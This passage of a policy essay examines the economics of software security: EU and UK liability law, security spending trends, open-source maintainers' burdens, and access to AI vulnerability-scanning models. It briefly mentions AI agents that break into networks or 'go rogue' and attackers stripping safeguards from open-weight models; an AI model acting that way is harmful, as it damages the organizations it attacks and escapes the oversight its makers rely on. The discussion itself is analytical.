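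The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the Product Liability Directive, removes several obstacles that have protected software makers. The original text applied to products marketed after December 9, 2026, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date to December 8. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Makers cannot use a license to escape liability to the person harmed, or reduce what they owe because a criminal also contributed to the damage. A court may reduce the compensation if the claimant was also at fault.

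The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence, or if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a victim win compensation. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, showing that it is likely can be enough. The maker can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

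But only individuals can claim, and only for losses from death, injury, property damage or destroyed data. The directive excludes property and data used for professional purposes. A family could seek compensation if an attacker used a defect to destroy its photographs. Maersk and Merck could not have used the directive to recover their business losses from NotPetya. In the earlier example, if the customers who lose $8 million are other businesses, the directive gives the software maker no new reason to protect them.

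The EU's NIS2 directive places duties on organizations that use software, including a duty to manage risks from their suppliers. A hospital might therefore refuse to buy from a vendor that patches slowly. This could reward vendors for making secure software even where no one can sue them, provided that regulators check that the hospital meets its duties.

### The United States and Britain

American policy has moved away from standards and liability. The Biden administration's 2023 strategy proposed shifting liability for insecure software to its makers. The Trump administration's March 2026 strategy contains no plans for new regulation or greater liability for US companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). It does promise to "address liability", but in a passage about reducing the burden of regulation (Wilson Sonsini,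 2026). The White House did not appear to have released the promised action plan with the strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

The government has also loosened its rules for its own suppliers. In January 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew a policy that required vendors to attest that they followed secure development practices. Each agency now sets its own requirements and may still ask for the attestation.

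Courts may change the law without new legislation. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe lawsuits over social media addiction in which a California court held that the platforms were not "products" but allowed negligence claims. In March 2026, a jury found that Instagram and YouTube had been negligently designed and operated. These cases concern injuries to people, so they do not remove the limit on claims for financial loss. Delta Air Lines has tested that limit by suing CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to go ahead.

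Britain regulates some products directly. Since April 2024, it has required makers of internet-connected consumer devices to avoid easily guessed default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the government introduced a bill to extend security duties to more of the companies that run other organizations' IT.

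British data protection law can also reach suppliers. In 2025 the data regulator fined Advanced, which supplies software to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after attackers got in through an account that did not require a second proof of identity. It also fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million for a breach in which staff took 58 hours to isolate an infected machine after an alert. Victims have more trouble winning compensation. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case about tracking iPhone users, the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of millions of people because it did not prove what harm each person had suffered.

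The law on harm caused by AI is less settled. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026) describes a draft statement in which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, tries to predict how English courts would apply existing law on negligence, strict liability and defamation. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that US negligence law should cover economic harm when an AI model's behavior closely resembles a serious wrong committed by a person. An agent that breaks into a company's network might be an example.

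Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models that people misuse or that go rogue. Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, calls on AI companies to propose a realistic way to hold them legally accountable for what their agents do. Such liability could reduce attacks by making AI companies more careful about who can use their models. But if the companies respond by restricting their models, defenders could lose useful tools, and attackers could switch to models from companies that these laws don't reach.

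### Could liability make security worse?

Long before AI could search for flaws, the Washington Legal Foundation (2004) argued that litigation does not always lead to better products, and that software developers were already responsible for some flaws. Later objections to liability mostly concern how companies would respond to new duties.

Small makers may struggle with the cost of complying with a security law. If compliance costs €50,000 a year, that is 5 percent of revenue for a company with €1 million in sales but 0.005 percent for one with €1 billion. Small companies also respond less to the threat of a lawsuit, because they cannot pay more than they have. A company with $500,000 in assets would gain at most $10,000 a year from the precaution that cuts its breach risk from 3 to 1 percent, even if a breach would cost others $10 million. Required insurance or basic security standards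 may work better for such companies than the threat of damages.

European law makes some allowances for small companies, such as not fining small makers for missing the 24-hour deadline for early warnings. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software component can also agree not to seek repayment from that company after compensating a victim, but the victim can still claim.

Open-source developers get broader exemptions. The Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that its makers do not earn money from. Under the act, foundations and companies that support important projects over a long period have lighter duties as "stewards" and face no fines. A manufacturer that builds open-source code into a commercial product must check the code, report any flaws it finds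 to the maintainers, and share any fixes it has written. These rules place most of the legal risk on companies that profit from the code, but volunteers may still receive more reports than they can handle.

Another objection is that companies will produce paperwork instead of improving security. Vought cited this as a reason for withdrawing the attestation policy, writing that the policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". AI makes this problem worse by letting companies generate polished policies and risk assessments without changing their software, but it also makes independent tests cheaper. A safe harbor could depend on whether a product withstands an outside test and how quickly its maker fixes any flaws found, which would be harder to fake than a document.

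Hindsight could also distort juries' judgments of negligence as AI uncovers old flaws. Suppose a flaw has a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever causing a $10 million loss. The expected harm is $1,000, so Hand's test does not require the vendor to make a $3,000 fix. But if an attacker does use the flaw, a jury may find the vendor negligent because a $3,000 fix would have prevented a $10 million loss. A vendor with a long list of known flaws would be especially exposed, because the flaw that attackers used might well be on it.

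Courts could reduce this bias by judging how the vendor managed all the flaws in its software, including whether it fixed the most dangerous ones first. Schneier argues that vendors can be held liable even if no software can be free of flaws, just as restaurants are responsible for some food-safety risks though they can't eliminate them all.

The Product Liability Directive gives makers a defense if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but the relevant period includes the time when the maker can still supply updates. If a new AI system in 2029 makes it possible to discover a flaw in a product released in 2027, a maker that still controls the product's updates will probably have to find and fix it. That seems reasonable for one flaw, but it could be a heavy burden if each new generation of models reveals thousands.

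Perhaps the most serious objection is that liability can discourage companies from looking for flaws. Suppose a maker can scan an old product for $1,000 and expects to find 50 flaws that would cost $150,000 to fix. If it scans and fixes only some of them, its records could later show that it ignored the rest. If not knowing about a flaw is a good legal defense, the maker may prefer not to scan.

The EU's reporting rules have a mild version of this problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty to report depends on what a maker knows, and that makers do not have to search all their old products. The duty continues after support ends, so a maker that stops watching for attacks on an old product will have less to report. But finding a flaw by scanning the product would not by itself trigger the duty, which covers only flaws that attackers are using.

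Lawmakers can weaken makers' incentive not to look for flaws by making the search a duty. The Cyber Resilience Act requires regular security testing during the support period, and the Product Liability Directive's defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the flaw, not on whether the maker knew about it. A safe harbor could also protect makers that search regularly and fix the worst flaws within a set time. Makers are also finding it harder to remain ignorant of flaws, since outside researchers and attackers can run the same cheap scans.

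### Evidence from disclosure laws and fines

Most US states passed laws in the 2000s that require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. These laws make breaches more expensive for the company, through the cost of the notices and the damage to its reputation. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses the states' different adoption dates to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6.1 percent on average.

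The effect is modest, and it does not prove that companies spent more on security, because people who received notices may have protected themselves by watching their accounts or changing their passwords. The laws also applied mainly to organizations that held personal data, rather than to the makers of the software that attackers broke into.

Large fines can have little effect on a company's decisions if regulators seldom impose them. Suppose a regulator fines one in ten breached companies $15 million. Cutting the annual risk of a breach from 3 percent to 1 percent then saves the company an expected $30,000 in fines. With the $40,000 it saves on its own losses, this justifies the $60,000 precaution. If the regulator fines only one in a hundred, the expected saving in fines falls to $3,000 and the precaution is no longer worth buying.

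The fines on Advanced and Capita show that regulators punish basic failures, but not whether other companies improved as a result. Testing that would require comparing companies' security before and after a change in the chance or size of a fine. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers one opportunity, because most of it won't apply to products placed on the market before December 11, 2027 unless their makers substantially modify them. Researchers could compare how quickly makers patch products sold just before and just after that date, although makers may use the same code and engineers for both.

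The better incentives from liability may lead companies to spend their security budgets more carefully rather than increase them, as the comparison of British and American banks suggests.

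## Who pays for better defense, and who is left out?

AI-driven attacks and flaw discovery sped up in 2026. Companies bought more security products that year, but most security budgets hardly grew. Spending is hardest to measure at the organizations with the weakest defenses, because most budget surveys cover large companies.

### Has spending risen?

The research firm Gartner publishes a widely quoted forecast of world security spending. In July 2025, it expected spending of $240 billion in 2026 (Gartner, 2025), and by September *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) had raised this to $244 billion. The forecast reached $248.9 billion in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026), an analyst's personal site. By September 2026 it had fallen to $247.5 billion. The forecast therefore rose about 1.4 percent during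 a year of much faster flaw discovery, and exchange rates may account for part of the increase.

Gartner also expects total IT spending to grow faster than security spending. It forecasts that IT spending will rise 15 percent in 2027, to $7.35 trillion (Gibson, 2026, *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*), while security spending will rise about 12 percent, to $276 billion. Security's share of the total would fall from 3.9 to 3.8 percent. This does not necessarily mean neglect of security, since much of the growth in IT spending is in AI infrastructure.

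Vendors' sales are better evidence than forecasts because customers have committed the money. Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast* compares 17 listed vendors and finds median revenue growth of 17.3 percent in their latest quarter. Acquisitions inflate some of the figures, and growth began recovering before Mythos. In Gartner's series, listed vendors' growth hit a low of 10.9 percent at the end of 2024 and has been above 14 percent in every quarter since.

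Average growth in security budgets, however, fell from 8 percent in 2024 to 4 percent in 2025, according to an annual survey of security chiefs by IANS, a security research firm, and the recruiter Artico Search (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*). It was 5 percent in 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*. The typical company's budget grew less than that average, since 55 percent of the 500 US executives in the 2026 survey had kept their budgets flat or cut them, according to Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*.

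A shift toward software within security budgets could explain why vendors grew so fast. In the IANS survey, software rose from 29 to 35 percent of the security budget. If a budget grows from $100 to $105, that shift raises software spending by 27 percent, from $29 to about $37, while spending on everything else, including staff, falls from $71 to $68. The shift may be sensible if AI has made software more productive, but it means that growth in vendors' sales overstates growth in total spending on defense.

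Plans exaggerate it much more. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, February 2026) reported on a survey, commissioned by a security vendor, in which 95 percent of 750 decision-makers planned to raise security budgets that year and 74 percent expected double-digit growth. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) found an average increase of 5 percent, the same as IANS. This is reason to be wary of BCG's finding that over 80 percent of about 300 security leaders are continuing to increase budgets into 2027. Still, companies often set budgets a year ahead, so any large response to Mythos might not appear until 2027. About a quarter of the security chiefs in the IANS survey expect to increase spending aggressively next year.

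### Which organizations are spending more?

Small companies already spend a larger share of their revenue on security than large ones do. The IANS budgets range from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those above $10 billion. That is about 1 percent of revenue for a company at $100 million and 0.3 percent for one at $10 billion.

Growth in security budgets also differed by sector. In 2025, budgets grew most slowly in healthcare, professional services, and retail and hospitality, and faster than average in finance, insurance and technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (2025). The evidence on retail conflicts, however. In a survey of large retail and hospitality companies, security spending rose from 0.57 to 0.75 percent of revenue that same year, as reported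 in Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*.

The latest European budget figures are for 2024. For *NIS Investments 2025*, Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025) surveyed 1,080 professionals in critical sectors, mostly at large organizations, on behalf of the EU's cybersecurity agency. The median security budget was €1.5 million, up from €1.4 million. Seventy percent said legal requirements were their main reason for investing, which suggests that regulation can increase security spending even when fear of attack does not.

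Official British statistics are the best data on small firms, though the interviews ended in December 2025. DSIT found that the share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48 to 41 percent in a year, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59 to 52 percent. Both had risen the year before. The Datatech Times' *CIRA survey* (2026) reports that three-quarters of Canadian organizations raised security spending in 2026, but fewer than before thought their budgets adequate. A separate survey of smaller Canadian firms found that only 48 percent had any form of cyber defense (HCAMag's *Fewer than half of Canadian SMEs feel vulnerable to cyber attacks*).

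These figures can't show whether underinvestment has grown or shrunk, because cheaper defense can justify a smaller budget, as in the Gordon–Loeb example. The model is easier to apply to a small firm with no defenses, since better tools give it a reason to start spending. About half of the Canadian firms had not started spending.

### Why is open source the hardest case?

In open-source software, most of the people who benefit from a fix don't do the work of making it. Suppose 10,000 companies use a free library, and fixing one flaw would save each of them $10 in expected losses, or $100,000 in total. At the prices in the earlier Firefox illustration, the fix would cost about $3,000. That is 30 cents per company if they split it, but no company would pay the full $3,000 to save itself $10.

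AI increases maintainers' workload but not their number. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5 percent of the security reports the project had received that year turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. About a fifth of all reports looked like AI-written nonsense, so most of the invalid ones had other causes. Three or four people handled each report, often for half an hour or more. If three people spent half an hour on each report, the team would spend 30 person-hours for every genuine vulnerability.

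Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty in January 2026. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities since 2019, and was a cheap way to find flaws while most people put some effort into their reports. But if AI can write a report for $1 and a valid one earns $1,000, sending reports is profitable if more than one in 1,000 is valid. The sender does not pay for the reviewers' time. A $20 deposit, forfeited if the report is invalid, would raise the break-even rate to about one in 50, but would also discourage honest beginners.

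Ending the bounty removed the reward for careful reports as well as careless ones. The maintainers still had to review reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, and they rejected most of them.

### Who is paying maintainers?

AI companies have mostly given open-source projects help with searching for vulnerabilities, which was already becoming cheap. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source organizations. The donations included $2.5 million for two security programs at the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. The credits can pay for AI to find vulnerabilities and to draft and test fixes, but they can't pay a maintainer to review those fixes.

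The donations are small compared with the work. In early November, maintainers had yet to patch 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If writing, testing, reviewing and releasing each fix cost $1,800, as in the Firefox illustration, fixing them all would cost about $8 million. At $150,000 each, $4 million could employ about 27 maintainers for a year. They would need time to learn the code before anyone could rely on their reviews, so a grant spread over several years is probably worth more than the same sum spent in one year.

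Governments could also pay for better defense. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds the upkeep of widely used open-source components, and had put more than €20 million into dozens of projects by the end of 2024. It is reasonable for taxpayers to fund this work because almost every company and public body uses the software. But governments can free ride too, because a fix that Germany pays for protects users in every other country.

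There is little evidence on what this money has achieved. Anthropic's count of patched flaws does not separate projects that received grants from those that did not. A fair test would compare how quickly similar projects resolve vulnerability reports with and without a paid reviewer.

### The price of running AI at scale

A single scan is cheap, but repeated scans of a large codebase are not. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of a search as

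q × (T_in·r_in + T_out·r_out) + C_tools.

Here q is the number of runs. T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and writes in each run, and r_in and r_out are the prices per token. C_tools covers other computing costs. Suppose a company does a thousand runs a week, each reading two million tokens and writing 100,000. The table uses the prices that Pesoli and colleagues list for three Claude models and leaves out C_tools.

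| Model | Cost per year | Share of a $1 million security budget | Share of a $30 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $650,000 | 65% | 2.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $390,000 | 39% | 1.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | $130,000 | 13% | 0.4% |

Discounts for repeated text and for work that can wait would lower these costs. A small company would also usually have less code to search. But the cost depends on the amount of code rather than on revenue, so a small software company with a large codebase could face nearly the same bill as a much bigger rival.

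### Who can use the strongest models?

Cost was one barrier, and restricted access was another. Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 organizations for the model's first two months, and then to about 200. Surnow notes that Anthropic chose these organizations partly for their strong security, so the best-protected companies got the best defensive tool. She expects small firms to remain without access to the most advanced models.

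There is a good argument for giving large suppliers access first, because a school benefits when Microsoft uses a strong model to fix Windows, even if the school itself has no access to Mythos. Restricted access does less for the school's own website, or for an accounting program whose small vendor also lacks access.

Access has since widened. In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Organizations in cybersecurity research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, and anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards. Those safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to test a network looks much the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an intruder. Surnow reports that prominent security researchers complained that such limits had made public models nearly useless to them.

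Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid the waiting list and the refusals. Until recently they were too weak for this work. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, cite research suggesting that small models run locally can now get competitive results in penetration testing. They expect the technology to favor attackers in the short term but think it may eventually spread good defensive practice.

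Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders cannot safely let their costs, access and independence depend on a few AI companies. Surnow describes a recent case that supports this argument, in which abrupt US government controls on two Anthropic models forced the company to cut off access broadly. A hospital that had built its defenses around one of those models would have suddenly lost them. Open-weight models prevent this, but the hospital would have to buy the hardware and hire someone to run it. Attackers can also use these models and remove any safeguards.

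For most schools, hospitals, local governments and small firms, fixing the problems an AI model finds is harder than getting a model. They run software that other people wrote, so they mainly need to know what they have, install patches and close unused accounts. If a free scan finds 40 problems and each takes three hours to fix, a school's only technician needs three weeks of full-time work to fix them all. Philippou and colleagues found that small organizations had more trouble than large ones hiring and keeping security staff. Even in their sample of mostly large organizations, 28 percent took more than three months to patch critical flaws.

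Surnow proposes that AI companies or trusted third parties scan small firms' networks without giving the firms the model. That would solve the problem of access, but to help the technician, the service would also have to make the repairs.

### Can suppliers do the work instead?

A supplier can spread a fixed cost over many customers. Keeping one person watching for intruders around the clock takes about five employees, because an organization has to cover 168 hours a week and allow for holidays and illness. At $120,000 each, they cost $600,000 a year, more than half of a $1 million security budget. A managed security provider, which watches many clients' systems at once, could divide that cost among 100 clients at $6,000 each.

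Small firms are slowly outsourcing more of their security. DSIT found that 44 percent of British businesses with fewer than ten employees had an outside security provider, up from 39 percent a year earlier. Gartner expects worldwide spending on managed security services to grow 10.8 percent in 2026, more slowly than the security market as a whole.

Buyers of security monitoring have trouble judging its quality. A provider that watches carefully and one that ignores most alerts can look the same until an attack, which is the problem Akerlof described in the market for used cars. According to DSIT, only 12 percent of the smallest businesses and 22 percent of small ones review the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 48 percent of large ones. A large customer that tests its provider may therefore also protect the provider's smaller clients.

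Cloud services go further, because the provider runs and patches the underlying machines. This saves a town council much of the work of maintaining its own email server. The council is still responsible for its accounts and passwords, which matter more in the cloud because, as Mandiant found, voice phishing and stolen credentials are more common ways in than exploits there.

Secure defaults can help with those accounts because they protect customers who never make decisions about security. Suppose an email provider has 100,000 small-business customers and turns on a second proof of identity for all of them. If 5 percent call for help and each call costs $20, the change costs the provider $100,000, or $1 per customer. If each business instead paid a consultant $100 to set it up, the total would be $10 million. But the provider pays for the calls and may lose annoyed customers, while most of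 the benefit goes to the customers who stay.

### What if the supplier fails?

Centralized defense replaces many small failures with a few large ones. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 5 percent annual chance of a breach, so about 50 are breached each year. They all move to a supplier that cuts the individual risk to 1 percent but has a 0.5 percent annual chance of a failure that exposes every client. The expected number of breaches falls to about 15 a year. Individual breaches account for 10 of these, and the other 5 are the yearly average from a supplier failure that would expose all 1,000 organizations at once.

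A thousand breaches at once do more harm than a thousand spread over decades. Hospitals cannot send patients to one another if they are all shut, and there are too few specialists to restore everyone's systems at the same time. In this example, the move still reduces total harm unless each breach in a mass failure is about eight times as damaging as an ordinary one. That seems unlikely for small shops, but it is possible for all the hospitals in a region, so they would have reason to keep working backups that do not depend on the supplier.

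The supplier's own risk is the least certain number here, and attackers can raise it by targeting suppliers, since a break-in that opens 1,000 networks is worth far more to them than one that opens a single shop's. In July 2021, a ransomware gang exploited flaws in Kaseya VSA, a program that IT providers use to manage their clients' computers. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses, most of which had never dealt with Kaseya directly. Philippou and colleagues warn that relying on outside providers is especially risky when those providers are also small and short of resources.

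Spreading the clients over four suppliers would cut the largest possible failure from 1,000 organizations to 250, but would lose some economies of scale. It would help little if all four suppliers used the same management program or AI model.

The market for security products is becoming more concentrated. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and CrowdStrike received 61 percent of the revenue that the 17 listed vendors added over the past year, partly through acquisitions. The three still receive only about 11 percent of the world's security spending, so concentration is mainly a danger in particular products, such as those that can crash or control every machine they protect. Suppliers can limit that danger by releasing updates in stages, which would have contained most of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

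### Sharing warnings

Organizations can also pool information about attacks without sharing a supplier. Organizations in many sectors have set up information sharing and analysis centers, which collect members' reports and pass on warnings. Bono's model gives a reason to expect large gains from shared evidence, but a company that reports an attack risks embarrassment and lawsuits while others get most of the benefit. Only 40 percent of British businesses that had noticed a breach or attack told anyone outside the organization about the most disruptive one.

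Speed matters more now than it did when attacks spread over weeks. In the PaperCut campaign, if a warning had led every remaining target to block the attack after the first hour, it could have spared as many as 317 of the 395 victims. An emailed bulletin read the next morning would have spared far fewer, and it would not have helped a school with no one to act on it.

Small organizations benefit most when a supplier uses security warnings to block threats automatically, because they rarely seek out official advice themselves. When DSIT asked British businesses where they had looked for information on security, 27 percent named outside consultants or IT providers and 1 percent named the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's source of guidance.

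Someone still has to pay for collecting the warnings. In the United States, a center called MS-ISAC long used federal funding to provide them free to state and local governments. The federal funding ended in September 2025, and the center began charging for membership. The fee is a minor expense for a large state, but it may keep out small towns, whose reports would have helped warn other members.
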